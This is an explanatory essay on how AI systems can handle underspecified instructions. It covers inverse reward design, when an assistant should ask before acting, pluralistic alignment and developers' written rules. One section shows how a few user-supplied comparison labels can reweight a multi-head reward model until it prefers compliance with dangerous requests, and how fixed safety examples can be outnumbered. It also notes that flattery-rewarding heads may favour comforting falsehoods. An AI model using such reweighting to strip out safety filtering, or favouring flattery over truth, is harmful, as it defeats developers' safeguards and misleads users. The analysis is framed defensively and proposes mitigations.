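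*Inverse reward design* is a way to reason about what an instruction leaves out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced it in a 2017 paper of that name, for robots whose designers write a reward function by hand. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the goal, whereas a standard robot would treat it as the goal itself. It assumes the designer chose that reward because it works well in the settings the designer had in mind.

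Let r be the true reward and r̃ the written one. The probability that a designer with goal r writes r̃ is

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × V(r̃, r)),

where V(r̃, r) is how well the robot would do by the true reward r if it followed r̃ in the design setting. A larger β means that the designer chooses more carefully. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible goal.

A robot has to cross a field to reach some gold. Going around the grass is worth 9. Crossing the grass is worth 10 if grass is harmless and 5 if the robot damages it. The designer can include a penalty for grass, which makes the robot go around, or leave it out. With β = 1, a designer who cares about the grass includes the penalty with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁵) = 0.98, and one who doesn't care includes it with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e¹⁰) = 0.27. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a written penalty raises the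 probability that the designer cares about the grass to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.27), or 79%.

Now suppose the robot meets lava, which was absent from the design setting. Goals that differ only in the value they assign to lava all predict the same written reward, so that reward does not change the robot's beliefs about lava. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe. If a shortcut across the lava has a 90% chance of saving 2 and a 10% chance of losing 100, its expected value is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2, and the robot should go around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this case with a robot that planned for the worst of several plausible rewards, and it avoided the lava.

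"Clean up my desktop" can be read the same way. The office worker was picturing a screen full of screenshots, and the phrase works well for those. She wasn't thinking of tax receipts, so her words provide almost no evidence about what to do with them.

The robot can only consider goals on its list, which may not include the intended one. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written. A robot that always plans for the worst case may also avoid every unfamiliar thing, including useful ones.

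### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an assistant considers one reading of a request 80% likely. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, acting on the wrong one loses L, and asking costs c in time and annoyance. If the answer always reveals the right reading, asking is worth 1 − c, while acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2L. Asking is better when

c < 0.2(1 + L).

For a reading with probability p, the condition is c < (1 − p)(1 + L). In the last bracket, 1 is the benefit the user misses if the assistant guesses wrong, and L is the damage the wrong guess does.

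| Example of a wrong guess | L | Value of acting at once | Asking is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders by month instead of by project | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Moving files that another program needs | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Losing an afternoon's work | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Deleting the tax receipts | 100 | −19.2 | 20.2 |

When L exceeds 4, doing nothing is better than acting on the guess, so asking should be compared with doing nothing, which has a value of 0. Asking then makes sense only if c is below 1, the value of the whole task. If c is above 1, the assistant should leave the task undone and say so.

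People also answer questions carelessly. If the reply identifies the right reading only 95% of the time, acting on it is worth 0.95 − 0.05L before subtracting the penalty for asking. For the tax receipts that is −4.05, which is still worse than doing nothing. Acting beats doing nothing only when the probability of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is about 99% for the receipts. A quick "yes" to "Shall I delete the old stuff?" is therefore not reliable enough, so the assistant should list the files.

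It is often better to make a wrong guess less harmful. Moving the receipts to a clearly named folder might reduce L from 100 to 0.5. Acting at once would then be worth 0.70, so a question could add at most 0.30. The assistant can also act and state its assumption. If the user can then correct a mistake with a penalty of r and still get the full benefit, this is worth 1 − 0.2r. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.15, stating the assumption is worth 0.90 and asking is worth 0.85.

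If a long task involves ten independent details and the assistant is 80% sure of each, it has only an 11% chance of getting them all right without asking. Ten separate questions would be tiresome, so the assistant should ask about the few details that matter all at once and state its assumptions about the rest.

All these figures depend on the 80% being accurate. If the true probability is 50% and L is 1, acting at once is worth 0, although the assistant's estimate is 0.60.

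### When people want different things

Asking the office worker can clarify what she wants, but it can't resolve a disagreement between her and her colleague about the shared folder. A single probability can obscure whether the uncertainty is about one person's wishes or comes from disagreement between people, as it does in pooled preference data.

Adapting to each user avoids such a conflict when each person gets a separate answer. The low-income students in the example by Siththaranjan and colleagues can read about the Pell Grant without taking anything away from wealthier students. The conflict is harder to avoid when people share an outcome, or when one person's answer affects someone else. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* notes that alignment research has mostly concerned a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should also consider other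 people's goals and well-being, and cites online platforms whose pursuit of user engagement contributed to misinformation.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect a variety of views. Suppose people are asked whether a man should lend money to his unreliable brother, and 60% say no, 30% say yes and 10% say it depends on the amount.

- An **Overton pluralistic** model sets out all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
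- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a particular perspective when somebody asks for it, such as that of a person who puts family first.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model, asked many times, says no in about 60% of its answers, yes in 30% and "it depends" in 10%.

These forms suit different purposes. The first would probably be most useful to the man deciding about his brother. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a poor way to answer a factual question that 30% of people get wrong. The first form requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and the second can be steered towards perspectives that no developer would want to serve. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard alignment training can make a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population less closely.

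HyRe is a method for the second form, but it uses labels instead of a description of the perspective. Its equally weighted average provides neither of the other two forms. If 60 of 100 heads score "no" highest, 30 score "yes" highest and 10 score "it depends" highest, with similar score gaps, the average picks "no" every time. Drawing one head at random for each answer would reproduce the heads' proportions, but there is no reason to expect the same proportions among people, since the heads differ mainly because of their random priors.

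### What developers tell their models to do

Developers turn some of these choices into instructions through written rules. OpenAI announced a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec's first value is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

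The Spec also limits how far a model may go in that direction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI thus uses informed preference mainly as a reason to raise a point with the user, which fits the case of the forgotten tax receipts.

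According to Mowshowitz's summary, the advice for ambiguous requests is to cover the different possibilities where practical, and otherwise to ask or offer a safer alternative. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, gives one of the Spec's examples. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed. This agrees with the calculation above, since changed bank details greatly raise both the chance of a mistake and the size of the loss.

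Under the new section on context, as KIberblick describes it, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the office worker has always sorted her files by project but now asks for folders by month, the model should sort them by month.

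The ranks come from OpenAI's "chain of command". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Defaults rank below these and cover requests that leave something open. For example, someone who asks for code might want an explanation or just a program that runs. The 2025 Spec explains that a model could sometimes derive the answer from general principles, but a fixed default makes its behaviour more predictable.

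Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance on everyday requests. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants a word that means "happy" may appreciate several suggestions, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. The two companies differ more in method than in these recommendations. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have increased this difference.

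Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*THE Journal*, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). This gives a clear answer when one reading of a request would break a rule. If tidying the desktop fully would mean getting around a lock on the shared folder, the assistant should leave that folder as it is. The ranking does not help the assistant choose between two permitted readings, such as sorting files by month or by project. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

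Written rules don't remove underspecification. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a user who wants advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes. A model could prioritize business effectiveness or social equity, and both are valid principles. If the rules don't rank them, the model's choice depends on its training.

The examples in such documents can be uninformative too. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Like the photographs of cows on grass, they fit more than one rule. An example about the office worker's receipts would be more useful if it included a reason to delete them, because then a model that follows instructions and a model that protects the user's interests would act differently.

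A model may not learn the intended rule, even when that rule is clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the current Spec.

### Limits on what users can teach a model

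A few labels can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody should be able to choose freely. Among the heads that Lee and colleagues trained were both strict and permissive ones. Suppose that, of 100 heads, 90 prefer refusals to dangerous requests and 10 prefer compliance. A user then supplies comparisons in which the compliant answer is always the chosen one. At HyRe's default temperature, the ten permissive heads together have the following share of the weight:

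| Harmful labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten permissive heads | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% |

If the heads score on similar scales, three labels are enough to reverse the reward model's preference. A crime novelist who prefers vivid scenes to evasive ones might supply the same kind of labels without meaning any harm, and the new weights would then apply to requests unrelated to fiction. The reward model only ranks answers, so the language model would still have to generate a dangerous one. But a developer who relies on the reward model to filter out such answers would lose that protection.

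A developer could add fixed safety examples to every adaptation set, but a determined user can outnumber them with harmful ones. With five fixed examples that favour refusal, a user needs eight harmful labels instead of three to give the permissive heads 69% of the weight. A separate safety check whose weights users cannot change does not have this weakness.

OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. In its 2025 Model Spec, the company committed to never letting personalisation in its consumer products override any principle above "guideline", the lowest level of authority. Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged in the 2026 version. Guidelines cover matters such as tone and style, and a model can adjust them in response to hints. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity change only if the user explicitly asks, so that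 the change is visible.

HyRe does not separate style from substance. Its labels are hints about what the user wants, and each head combines the two. A user who tends to pick flattering answers increases the weight of heads that reward flattery, and those heads may also rate a comforting falsehood above an unwelcome truth. To keep style and substance separate, a developer would have to reweight only heads known to differ in style, or score accuracy with a part of the system that doesn't adapt.

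Limits also have drawbacks. A strict rule about dangerous requests can get in the way of a nurse asking about overdoses or a security researcher testing a network. Whoever sets the limit also decides whose wishes count, and may set it too tightly to avoid criticism. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could restrict intellectual freedom only where it considers them necessary for the wide range of people who use its models.

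Defenders of reweighting can reply that a developer can log the weights and check their effects. An auditor can recompute the weights exactly from a user's labels and the heads' predictions, and see which label changed them. A prompted model may shift just as far towards permissive behaviour, but it has no comparable numbers to record.

Because the heads never change, testing a new set of weights also takes little computation. A developer can run 200 pairs of answers to dangerous requests through the reward model once and store every head's score for each answer, 40,000 numbers in all. Checking a new user's weights then takes about 40,000 multiplications without running the model again, whereas a model fine-tuned for each user would have to process every pair again. If the reweighted model prefers the safe answer in all 200 pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on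 similar pairs is below about 1.5%.

An auditor learns more by testing the weights than by reading them. An auditor who reads that head 37 has a weight of 0.12 can't infer anything about behaviour until someone has found out what head 37 prefers, and heads built on random priors have no names to indicate this. The named attributes that Cao and colleagues used are easier to interpret. An audit also covers only the dangers in its test set, and it can't show whether the weights match what the user wanted.

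Keeping the labels for an audit also creates a privacy problem, since a person's choices can reveal their health, beliefs or finances. KIberblick reports that the current Spec requires models to keep personal information in its proper context. In the Spec's example, a user once mentioned her pregnancy, and a message the model drafts to her colleagues must not reveal it. A log of her labels might reveal the pregnancy to an auditor, so a developer would have to restrict who can read the log and delete it when auditors no longer need it.
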